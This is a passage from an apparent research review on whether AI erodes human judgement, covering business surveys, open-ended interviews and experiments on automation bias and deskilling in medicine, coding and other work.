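The leading barriers in 2026 were again practical. Ingham reports that 67% of firms using AI, and 78% of those planning to, cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of how they could use it. Among firms that did not use AI, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return. These shares are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the barriers were described differently.

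### Over-reliance as a worry about society

In the 2025 research, over-reliance came up only in the longer interviews, where people could raise it without being given a list. Asked about the main challenges of deploying AI safely in their industry, firms most often mentioned data security and output accuracy. Large firms tended to put security first, while smaller firms tended to put accuracy first. Others mentioned cost, their own poor understanding of AI, or colleagues who disliked change. Asked about risks specific to their industry, firms commonly also mentioned physical safety and job losses, and some feared a loss of creativity.

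The answers changed when the interviewers asked about AI across all industries and society. Firms then spoke of businesses becoming over-reliant on AI and of people losing contact with one another, and DSIT describes the potential loss of human oversight as "a major worry". Many firms also expected significant job losses in the wider economy but not in their own industry.

There are at least two possible explanations. Firms that use AI mostly for emails and marketing may be right that they have little judgement to lose, while a hospital or a bank has more. Or people may trust their own firm to be more careful than others, in which case their worry about society is a more accurate guide to the risk. DSIT did not count these answers, so we know that some firms raise the worry unprompted, but not how many.

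Most of the firms also said that using AI safely requires human oversight. One medium-sized retailer had "a lot of trust in AI", provided that a person oversaw it and the firm had vetted it thoroughly first. As long as a firm like this believes that it has such oversight, losing human judgement will not seem like a reason to hold back from using AI.

### Other official surveys

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about AI in a voluntary fortnightly survey of businesses. The survey is larger than DSIT's and had a response rate of 26.7% in June 2026. It excludes finance and insurance, and public-sector health and education, so it too misses much of the work in which people worry most about judgement.

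The ONS asked firms whether anything had prevented or delayed them from adopting AI in the previous three months. Of firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, reaching about 18% among firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost was a barrier for between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size. Employee concerns, regulation and the availability of products were less common barriers.

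"Employee concerns" is the closest of these to a worry about judgement, but it covers any objection staff might have, including fear for their jobs. It also captures the worry only if staff have it, tell the firm, and slow adoption as a result, so a director's own fear that staff will stop thinking would not fit. ONS left "other" answers out of its published results, so a firm that wrote in over-reliance would not appear in them.

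Official surveys elsewhere have similar purposes. According to ONS, the American Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects data on the use of AI and its effects on production and labour, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, measures how many enterprises have adopted it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, economists at universities and central banks, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the use of AI and its effects on jobs, productivity and output. Economic policy depends on these quantities, but a decline in judgement might not affect any of them for years.

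### One person answering for a firm

All these surveys depend on how much one respondent knows about the business. ONS found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026. In a separate survey, 55% of employed people said they used it for work or education. The two figures measure different things, but ONS suggests that part of the gap comes from employees using AI tools independently. Respondents at larger firms were also much more likely to be unsure how extensively their firm used AI. DSIT acknowledges that its survey cannot detect "shadow AI", which staff use without the firm's knowledge, so respondents cannot report whether anyone checks its output.

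Employers and employees can also expect different effects from AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Their beliefs about judgement could also differ, but a survey with one respondent per firm would not show this.

In the car-parts factory, DSIT's interviewer would have asked for the person responsible for technology, not the safety manager who decides whether to stop the line. The person responsible for technology could see that the safety manager approves every recommendation, and might sincerely report "significant input or checking", but only the safety manager would know whether she still looks at the line before approving.

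## What people say in open questions and interviews

Survey respondents who see "over-reliance" in a list of options can tell that other people worry about it, and may tick it without having thought about it before, whereas an open question doesn't give them that hint. If people mentioned lost judgement only when a list offered it, the high shares in many surveys could result from the lists. Some firms in DSIT's longer interviews raised over-reliance unprompted, and two larger studies counted how many people raised similar worries.

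How researchers sort the answers still matters, because a large share of answers fall into a broad category, just as a large share of ticks go to a broad option in a closed question.

### Americans in their own words

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Pew is a non-profit that sells neither AI nor training. It recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, which gives it a better sample than the sponsored surveys have, although the response rate across all stages of recruitment was only about 3%.

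Respondents rated AI's benefits and risks for society. Those who gave a high or low rating explained their main reason in their own words, and the researchers coded each explanation into one or more categories. Among the 18% of adults who rated the benefits low, about a third mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections. This was also the most common reason among the 57% who rated the risks high. In that group, 27% gave this reason, 18% mentioned harm to accurate information, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and 11% feared crime and other malicious uses.

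Each of these shares is based on only some of the adults surveyed. A third of 18% is 6% of all adults, and 27% of 57% is about 15%. Some people probably gave the same reason for both ratings, so between 15% and 21% of adults raised the erosion of abilities or connections at least once.

In response to a direct question in the same survey, 51% said they were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and another 31% were somewhat concerned. So 82% expressed at least some concern when prompted, but at most about one in five raised anything similar themselves. Prompting may not explain the whole gap, because people who gave AI a middling rating had no chance to explain it, and those who did explain were giving a main reason rather than listing every worry. Still, both figures come from the same sample in the same week, which makes this the clearest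 available example of how much the question format affects the answers.

The category also covers more than judgement, since it includes laziness, creativity and relationships. Other questions in the survey asked about some of these abilities separately, and let people say that AI would make each one better, worse or neither. For creative thinking, 53% expected a decline and 16% an improvement. The figures were 50% and 5% for forming meaningful relationships, and 40% and 19% for making difficult decisions, the ability closest to judgement. The public therefore seems to worry somewhat less about decisions than about creativity and relationships, and many of the answers about erosion may have little to do with judgement. One answer that did concern judgement came from a schoolteacher, who feared that children would pass every difficulty on to AI and never learn to solve problems themselves.

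Even unprompted answers draw on what people have seen and read. Eileen Yam, who worked on the survey, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the open answers mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The question was also about society, and DSIT's interviews suggest that people raise fears about society that they don't have about their own firm. Pew Research Center's open answers show that the worry exists among the public even when no list suggests it, but they don't show how many employees have it about their own workplace.

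### Interviews with Claude users

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, collected far more open answers. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. It published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed set of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. It first asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. It later asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against this vision or their values. Claude then classified the interviews, and a single interview could count towards several concerns. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% raised none.

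| Concern | Share raising it | What the category covers | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | False statements, fake citations, the burden of checking | None (inaccuracy) |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages | None (job loss) |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive, forced adoption of AI | Decisions passing to the system |
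| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Skill loss through over-reliance, students bypassing learning, weaker critical thinking | Deskilling, or failure to form judgement |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability, too little democratic oversight | Nobody answering for the decision |

Loss of judgement is spread over at least two of these categories, autonomy and atrophy, so its rank depends on whether they are combined. Between 21.9% and 38.2% of people raised at least one of the two, depending on how many raised both. A combined category would rank above unreliability unless more than 70% of those who raised atrophy also raised autonomy. However, the autonomy category includes people who object to having AI forced on them, which is a different complaint.

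Each worry's share of all the concerns people raised can be roughly compared with its share of all ticks in surveys that used lists. Over-reliance or the loss of skills received about 24% of ticks in both the American safety survey and Resume Now's list of workforce issues. Autonomy and atrophy together made up about 17% of the concerns that Claude users raised. The populations differ, but the lower figure is consistent with lists prompting some people to report the worry.

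Anthropic also classified whether people were speaking from experience. Across the whole interview, 17% discussed cognitive atrophy as a harm, and 46% of these had seen it in themselves or others. By comparison, 79% of those who discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions had experienced it directly. Teachers reported signs of atrophy most often (24%), presumably in their students, followed by academics (19%) and students (16%). Only 4% of tradespeople had seen it. One respondent in South Korea had earned excellent grades by memorising AI's answers. A lawyer in Israel described something closer to deskilling. They saved time by reviewing contracts with AI, but had begun to wonder whether they were losing the ability to read them unaided.

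Reports like these are better evidence than a forecast, but a teacher who sees weaker essays can't be sure that AI caused them. Only people with an account could take part, so the sample also leaves out anyone who avoids AI altogether for fear of losing a skill. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since people described what they hoped for before saying what might spoil it.

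According to Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude also drafts the interview guide from goals that researchers set. A mistaken idea of what counts as autonomy could therefore affect both the questions and the classification, and interviewing more people wouldn't correct it. Anthropic also sells the product its interviewees use, although it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their fear of becoming dependent on it.

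### Professionals who choose whether to use AI

Interview studies of people at work are too small to measure how common a worry is. If three of 16 interviewees raise one, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%, even if the researchers had chosen the 16 at random, which they rarely do. A long conversation can show the order in which things happen, such as whether someone stopped checking before or after losing the ability to check. It can also bring out reasons that no survey listed.

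*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 people in the United States. Six worked in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. All had direct experience of AI tools in their field or had worked closely with practitioners who had. The interviews took place between October 2023 and October 2024 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts.

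Many of these people saw their own judgement as a reason to limit their use of AI. Doctors and lawyers trusted their experience partly because it covered context that a model would miss, such as what a particular patient cares about. Journalists, who often write about subjects outside their expertise, were more willing to let AI search documents for them. The doctors and lawyers may have trusted their own judgement too much, since Meehl's successors found that experts overrule formulas too often. The interviews don't show whether they did, because nobody compared the participants' decisions with the AI's.

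One participant from the legal profession objected that a risk score from software can't be cross-examined. Courts used to hear from probation officers and other experts about whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, and a defence lawyer could question them. Now the lawyer may receive a score instead. Even if the score is more accurate than the probation officer, the defendant has lost a chance to argue that the case is an exception. The objection fits both the worry about decisions passing to a system and the worry that nobody answers for them.

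Participants in several fields raised liability. One from the public sector listed the parties who might be responsible for a medical AI's mistake, from the programmer to the hospital to the doctor at the end of the process. Another, from medicine, did not want to follow an algorithm's instructions unless someone also took the liability away. Responsibility was clearer for lawyers, who remain responsible to the client even if the software company offers compensation. These people were describing Elish's moral crumple zone as people who could end up in it, and they responded by avoiding the tool.

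A participant in the legal interviews said that AI can find the relevant documents in a case far faster than a junior lawyer can, but that it was valuable to be the associate who had read everything. When a firm automates the search, it no longer has an associate who knows the whole case, and junior lawyers miss reading that would help them develop judgement.

Some of the participants' complaints about the quality of AI are probably out of date. One participant repeated a test in which a chatbot had once produced an offensive stereotype and found that it no longer did. Better software would not resolve the objections about cross-examination and liability.

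### Cardiac-care staff who expected to over-rely

Yu and Talwalkar's participants talked about tools in general. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling tried one before a 15-minute interview. Each participant reviewed a year of blood pressure, sleep, physical activity and other data for six invented patients, and adjusted each patient's exercise plan. For three of the patients, the charts came with an AI summary. Participants then used a chatbot to explore the data.

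Fifteen of the 16 participants found the summaries valuable, often because they had so little time with patients. With the summaries, many read the summary and then checked particular charts to confirm it, instead of looking through all the charts and forming a view. This saves effort, but someone who looks for confirmation may miss whatever the summary left out. People could begin to over-rely on summaries this way without deciding to stop checking. At least one participant still checked carefully enough to notice that a summary had described a patient's normal blood pressure as high.

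In the interviews, one participant feared that people would trust a recommendation completely and stop thinking about it. Another worried about deskilling, expecting AI to make sports scientists "a little bit lazier". Yet this same participant had considered using the chatbot and no longer reviewing the raw data at all.

These were predictions, mostly about other people, because a 75-minute session is too short for anyone to lose a professional skill. The researchers also found that participants who trusted the summaries more were more confident in their exercise plans (a correlation of 0.46), and took this to suggest that reliance rises with trust. But people can be confident in a plan without having relied on the summaries, and average confidence was almost the same with the summaries as without them (4.38 and 4.27 out of 5). The summaries were also largely accurate, so trusting them may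 have been reasonable. A test of over-reliance would have to include wrong summaries and count how many people followed them.

Several participants wanted AI to offer tips on physical activity but leave prescribing exercise to specialists. Two thought it would be most useful to doctors with less training in exercise. However, these doctors are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Students who surrendered judgement and reclaimed it

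The fullest description of judgement being lost over time comes from students. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a one-semester course in autumn 2025. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The students completed three surveys, and eight of the 16 teams joined 90-minute focus groups after the project. One researcher coded the transcripts and written answers and discussed the themes with colleagues. The researchers chose the word "surrender" themselves and did not present it to the students.

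Almost all the students began the course confident in their programming, but 20 of the 43 had never done web development. They had two weeks to design the first version and two weeks to build it, so they used AI to get started. In focus groups, students repeatedly said they had made the main design decisions themselves. Yet one had asked AI which files the system needed and what to put in them, which settles much of a system's design. Like the recruiters in *Resume-ing Control*, the student had let AI make a decision without noticing.

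Some teams soon had code they could not evaluate. When the moderator asked what they did with output they couldn't check, one student said they would "try to keep going" and another suggested crossing your fingers, while four others nodded. When the code failed, students asked the AI to repair it or switched to another model. This sometimes worked, but the students still didn't understand the problem. Other repairs added more code that nobody understood, which made the next failure harder to solve without AI.

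Several students then stopped caring about the project. They felt ashamed of depending on AI, or felt that the work wasn't theirs. The researchers think this kept the cycle going, because a student who takes no pride in a project has little reason to learn how it works.

It is less clear that the students relied too much on the AI at each step. One explained that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason to distrust it. If that was true, accepting its suggestions may often have been their best option, and every team did deliver a system. Their deeper problem was that they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Most had never been able to do so with these tools, so "failure to form judgement" describes their position better than "deskilling".

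Some students got out of the cycle. The teachers relaxed the deadlines and, halfway through, gave a lecture and a practical class on working with AI. One team left its project almost entirely to AI, and it failed badly just before the first deadline. All the team's members then spent three hours watching tutorials on the software framework they were using, and only after that did they see that the AI was handling it poorly. Other students made the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plan before it wrote any code, or had it explain each line. One student who had used the same tools in an earlier job reviewed all the AI's code from the start and never got into the cycle.

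How well the students knew the tools seems to have mattered more than how much they used AI. One student still relied on it heavily in the second half of the course, but kept each chat to a single problem and felt more in control of the results. The researchers can't say which change helped most, because the new deadlines, the teaching and the students' growing experience all came at about the same time. The study also had no comparison group without AI, and a large, open-ended project can overwhelm beginners even when they don't use it.

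Cassee and colleagues could not count how many students gave up their judgement, and several students described both losing and regaining it. The focus groups also left out teams with serious conflicts, and participants recalled events in front of their teammates.

The course surveys showed little sign of any of this. After each phase, almost all the students agreed that AI had saved them time or helped them reach their goals. However, 15 of 37 students after the first phase, and 14 of 38 after the second, disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture, which was the closest the surveys came to a warning. An employer who asked new staff only whether AI was useful would probably get similarly favourable answers, even from people who could no longer explain their own work.

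## Experiments and workplace records

Surveys and interviews record what people believe AI does to their judgement. To test those beliefs, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without AI, or with good and bad advice from it. Over-reliance is the easiest to test, because researchers can give people wrong advice and count within an hour how many follow it. To test for deskilling, they need people who have used AI for months and then work without it. Testing whether juniors fail to form judgement means comparing them with a second group who learned the same work without AI. As a result, many experiments cover over-reliance, but only a handful of studies cover lost or missing skills.

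### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

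Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice had errors in only three of the six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed-advice group's average probably includes some who never read the errors.

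The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have alone. Some of the 14-point difference may be due to help the second group didn't get rather than judgement it gave up. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, counts trials that lack a necessary comparison as signals of harm rather than demonstrations of it. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a hospital would tolerate from a working system.

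In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

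This is an easy way to recover some of the loss, but it may not have restored anyone's judgement. A physician who doubts the advice because the light is red is relying on a second machine. That works only when the other models don't make the same mistake, and the test of nine models that Hill cites suggests they often do.

Planted errors also don't show how often a real system would mislead people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that an AI system made itself. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw one from CORA, an AI assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to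 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think the citations supported it. If the citations did cause the difference, a feature that lets people check an answer also made them more willing to accept a wrong one. The same could happen to a safety manager whose software quotes the maintenance manual.

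Over-reliance does little damage in total when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of software for reading lung tissue samples, with 5,264 observations by pathologists who had AI assistance. Accuracy fell after they saw the AI's prediction in 32 of these observations, and in only 12 (0.2%) the cause was clearly that they had adopted a wrong prediction. But the prediction was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one wrong prediction in ten led a pathologist into an error. The 0.2% would matter most to a hospital choosing software, but the one in ten is more relevant to concerns about pathologists' judgement, and that rate would do much more harm with a less accurate system.

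### Puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in all, including people working without AI. It introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to deliberately handing it a task, as one does with a calculator. The experiments used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. A well-known example asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

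In the main experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The loss of 14.3 points understates the effect of bad advice, because participants consulted ChatGPT on only 52.8% of the puzzles for which its advice was faulty. If ChatGPT had no effect when they didn't consult it, consulting it lost them about 14.3 / 0.528, or 27 points. By the same reasoning, consulting an accurate ChatGPT gained them about 46 points.

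Shaw and Nave report that people who consulted a faulty ChatGPT followed it 79.8% of the time, but this is a poor measure of how often they surrendered their judgement. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the bad advice would have made a mistake anyway. The figure also doesn't separate people who accepted the answer without thinking from those who thought about it and agreed.

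Participants were also not clearly unwise to use ChatGPT, which was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone. Averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, people with ChatGPT got about 51% right, against 45.8% for those without it. Their confidence should worry an employer more. People with ChatGPT rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, and those who had received more faulty advice were not significantly less confident.

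Another of the experiments gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% among other participants. But the incentives also improved people's unaided work. Without AI, 64.2% of the motivated group's answers were correct, compared with 45.5% with a faulty ChatGPT, a gap of almost 19 points. The other participants' accuracy fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a gap of about 12 points. Motivated people made fewer mistakes overall, but faulty advice reduced their accuracy by at least as much as it did for the others.

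A 30-second limit on each puzzle made people's scores depend heavily on whether ChatGPT was accurate. Under this limit, people who consulted it at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty. People working alone under the limit got 32.6% right. This fits Bainbridge's concern about operators who must step in quickly.

The experiments took place in single sessions, with volunteers from a university laboratory and an online panel. Nobody told the volunteers that ChatGPT would be wrong so often, and their own mistakes would harm no one. The puzzles have one correct answer that a person can work out, so they test reasoning more than the weighing of consequences.

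Good judgement includes knowing when not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline any question. In one, the researchers analysed responses from 310 Americans randomly assigned to answer six questions with or without the option of consulting an AI. People were less willing to decline to answer when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. In the car-parts factory, the equivalent would be a night supervisor who used to ring the safety manager about an odd reading but now acts on the software's recommendation.

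### Workers who used AI too little

People can also lose accuracy by trusting their own judgement too much. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bottle or truck. The study analysed the work of 449 freelancers. Each worker chose a category, saw an AI recommendation, and could switch to it. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would score them, and a higher score improved their chance of being rehired at double pay.

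For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of images and were 76.4% accurate, while the others switched on 30.5% and were 79.1% accurate. Workers in the visible group switched less even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI.

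Both groups would have done better to accept every recommendation, since the AI was 85% accurate and no worker matched that alone. Visibility didn't make workers more selective, since the loss of accuracy was about what Almog would have expected from cancelling some of the private group's switches at random.

Almog found that the workers worried that relying on AI would make them look as if they doubted themselves. Workers could pick one quality for the firm to praise in public feedback. When the feedback would not mention their use of AI, most chose effort and 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence rose to 25.8% when workers expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used AI more than average.

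The worry had some basis. When rehired workers scored each other's records, they took off about 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. Three extra switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the scorers could earn more by picking the most accurate partner.

Almog explains the behaviour with a simple rule. Let p be the worker's confidence that her own answer is right, κ the chance that the AI is right, and λ the penalty she expects for switching, in units of accuracy. If nobody sees her switch, she should do so whenever p is below κ. If somebody does, she switches only when

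p < κ − λ.

If the advice had an 85% chance of being right (κ) and the penalty was as large as the one the rehired workers imposed (λ = 0.36), she would keep her own answer whenever she was at least 49% sure of it, so she would sometimes reject advice that was much more likely to be right than her own answer.

An employer who tracks how often staff override AI, to check that they are still thinking, could therefore get more overrides without better decisions. The experiment lasted about half an hour and used images with known answers, so it doesn't show how people behave when the right decision is open to dispute. But doctors have made little use of AI's help on harder work. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

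The point at which people can see the AI's answer may partly explain why some experiments find too much reliance on AI and others too little. Almog's workers had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask ChatGPT before thinking at all. Almog's workers also knew how accurate the AI was. The tasks differ too much for the timing explanation to be more than a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving people the same task and varying whether they see the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

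### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors performed without AI once they were used to it. They studied 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. All were done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for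 the fall was about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The main objection to the study by Budzyń and colleagues is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The patients were different people, and critics note that the doctors did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so they may have been tired or hurried. Sánchez therefore classes the result as a signal, and concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

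The speed of the fall is also surprising. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it seems unlikely that they forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marker and searched less actively when it was absent. That would still harm patients, but a doctor could probably correct this habit faster than regain a lost skill. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to test this.

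A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

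| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, after adjusting for differences between individual doctors but not between their patients. The odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before for experienced doctors (95% range 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 times as high for inexperienced ones (0.79 to 1.34). At the lower end of the range for experienced doctors, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so on this evidence a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

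The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm. In the trial where detection rose to 54.8%, much of the gain came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors come to depend on AI mainly for finding the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure could miss a resulting loss of skill because it leaves most of those growths out.

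Experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues, like the Polish study, had no comparison group, so other changes could have hidden a decline in Norway or produced the one seen in Poland. The two studies make it plausible that some experienced doctors perform worse for a time when AI is taken away, but they don't suggest that this happens wherever hospitals introduce it.

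### A year with a radiotherapy planning tool

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the use of AI for longer, but with observation and interviews instead of a test. For a year they studied 42 staff at a five-site North American hospital system that had begun using radiotherapy planning software, which they call RadPlan. It proposes a radiation dose for each part of the body, and specialists review and adjust it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and in 52 sessions they watched staff work and asked them to think aloud.

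The software succeeded by the hospital's own measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But the researchers noticed that people were working differently. One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the dose plans, used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. She told them the result was decent and it was tempting to accept it. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", because he less often had an immediate sense that something in a plan was off.

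Even sceptics accepted RadPlan's plans for routine tumours, which was probably reasonable. Experienced doctors were more careful with unusual cases. Less experienced staff, who had done little planning by hand and so had the least to compare it with, sometimes trusted RadPlan on complex cases too.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the software. The researchers then asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch, and they finished it but took longer than they used to. This is weak evidence of deskilling, since Ehsan and colleagues describe the exercise as informal and give no times from before or after. They acknowledge that later studies would have to measure how fast skills decline.

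The staff also had something to gain from reporting a loss. The researchers had added a feature that showed who had changed earlier plans and why. One oncologist said that in one month it had helped staff catch 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed, and the team used its records to argue against a staff cut. Employees who fear for their jobs may describe their expertise as both essential and under threat. Their accounts could still be true, and the breaches are a good reason to keep people who can spot them.

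Some staff tried to protect their skills without being told to. One made a plan each week without RadPlan. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet resembles the practice that trainees in the car-parts factory lost when they stopped guessing whether a warning was real. Nobody tested whether these habits preserved skills.

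### Learning to code with AI

For a randomised trial of learning, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All had to complete short programming tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them, and the other half worked with the documentation and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

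The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who let it write or repair everything generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. But the participants chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more able. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to debug. The Canadian students who reclaimed control of their project described something similar.

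Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI for writing code and would not have wished for this result. The trial's main weakness is that participants worked for only about an hour and took the quiz straight afterwards. The AI group might have caught up within a week of using Trio at work, or the gap might have widened. A quiz on one library is also very different from deciding whether a system is safe to release. The trial can't confirm lawyers' forecast that juniors will take longer to develop judgement that others trust, but it shows one way such a delay could begin.

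The inexperienced doctors in Norway are the closest comparison over a longer period. Each had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found more polyps while the AI was running, but after nearly two years on average, they were no better without it than they had been at the start. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. Working with AI may have taught the doctors nothing, or it may have replaced practice that would have improved their skills. They may also have reached a level at which more practice makes little difference. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the result is particularly uncertain for trainees. Only a group who trained without AI over the same period could show which explanation is right.

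### Reported and measured thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week how it had affected their thinking, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced.

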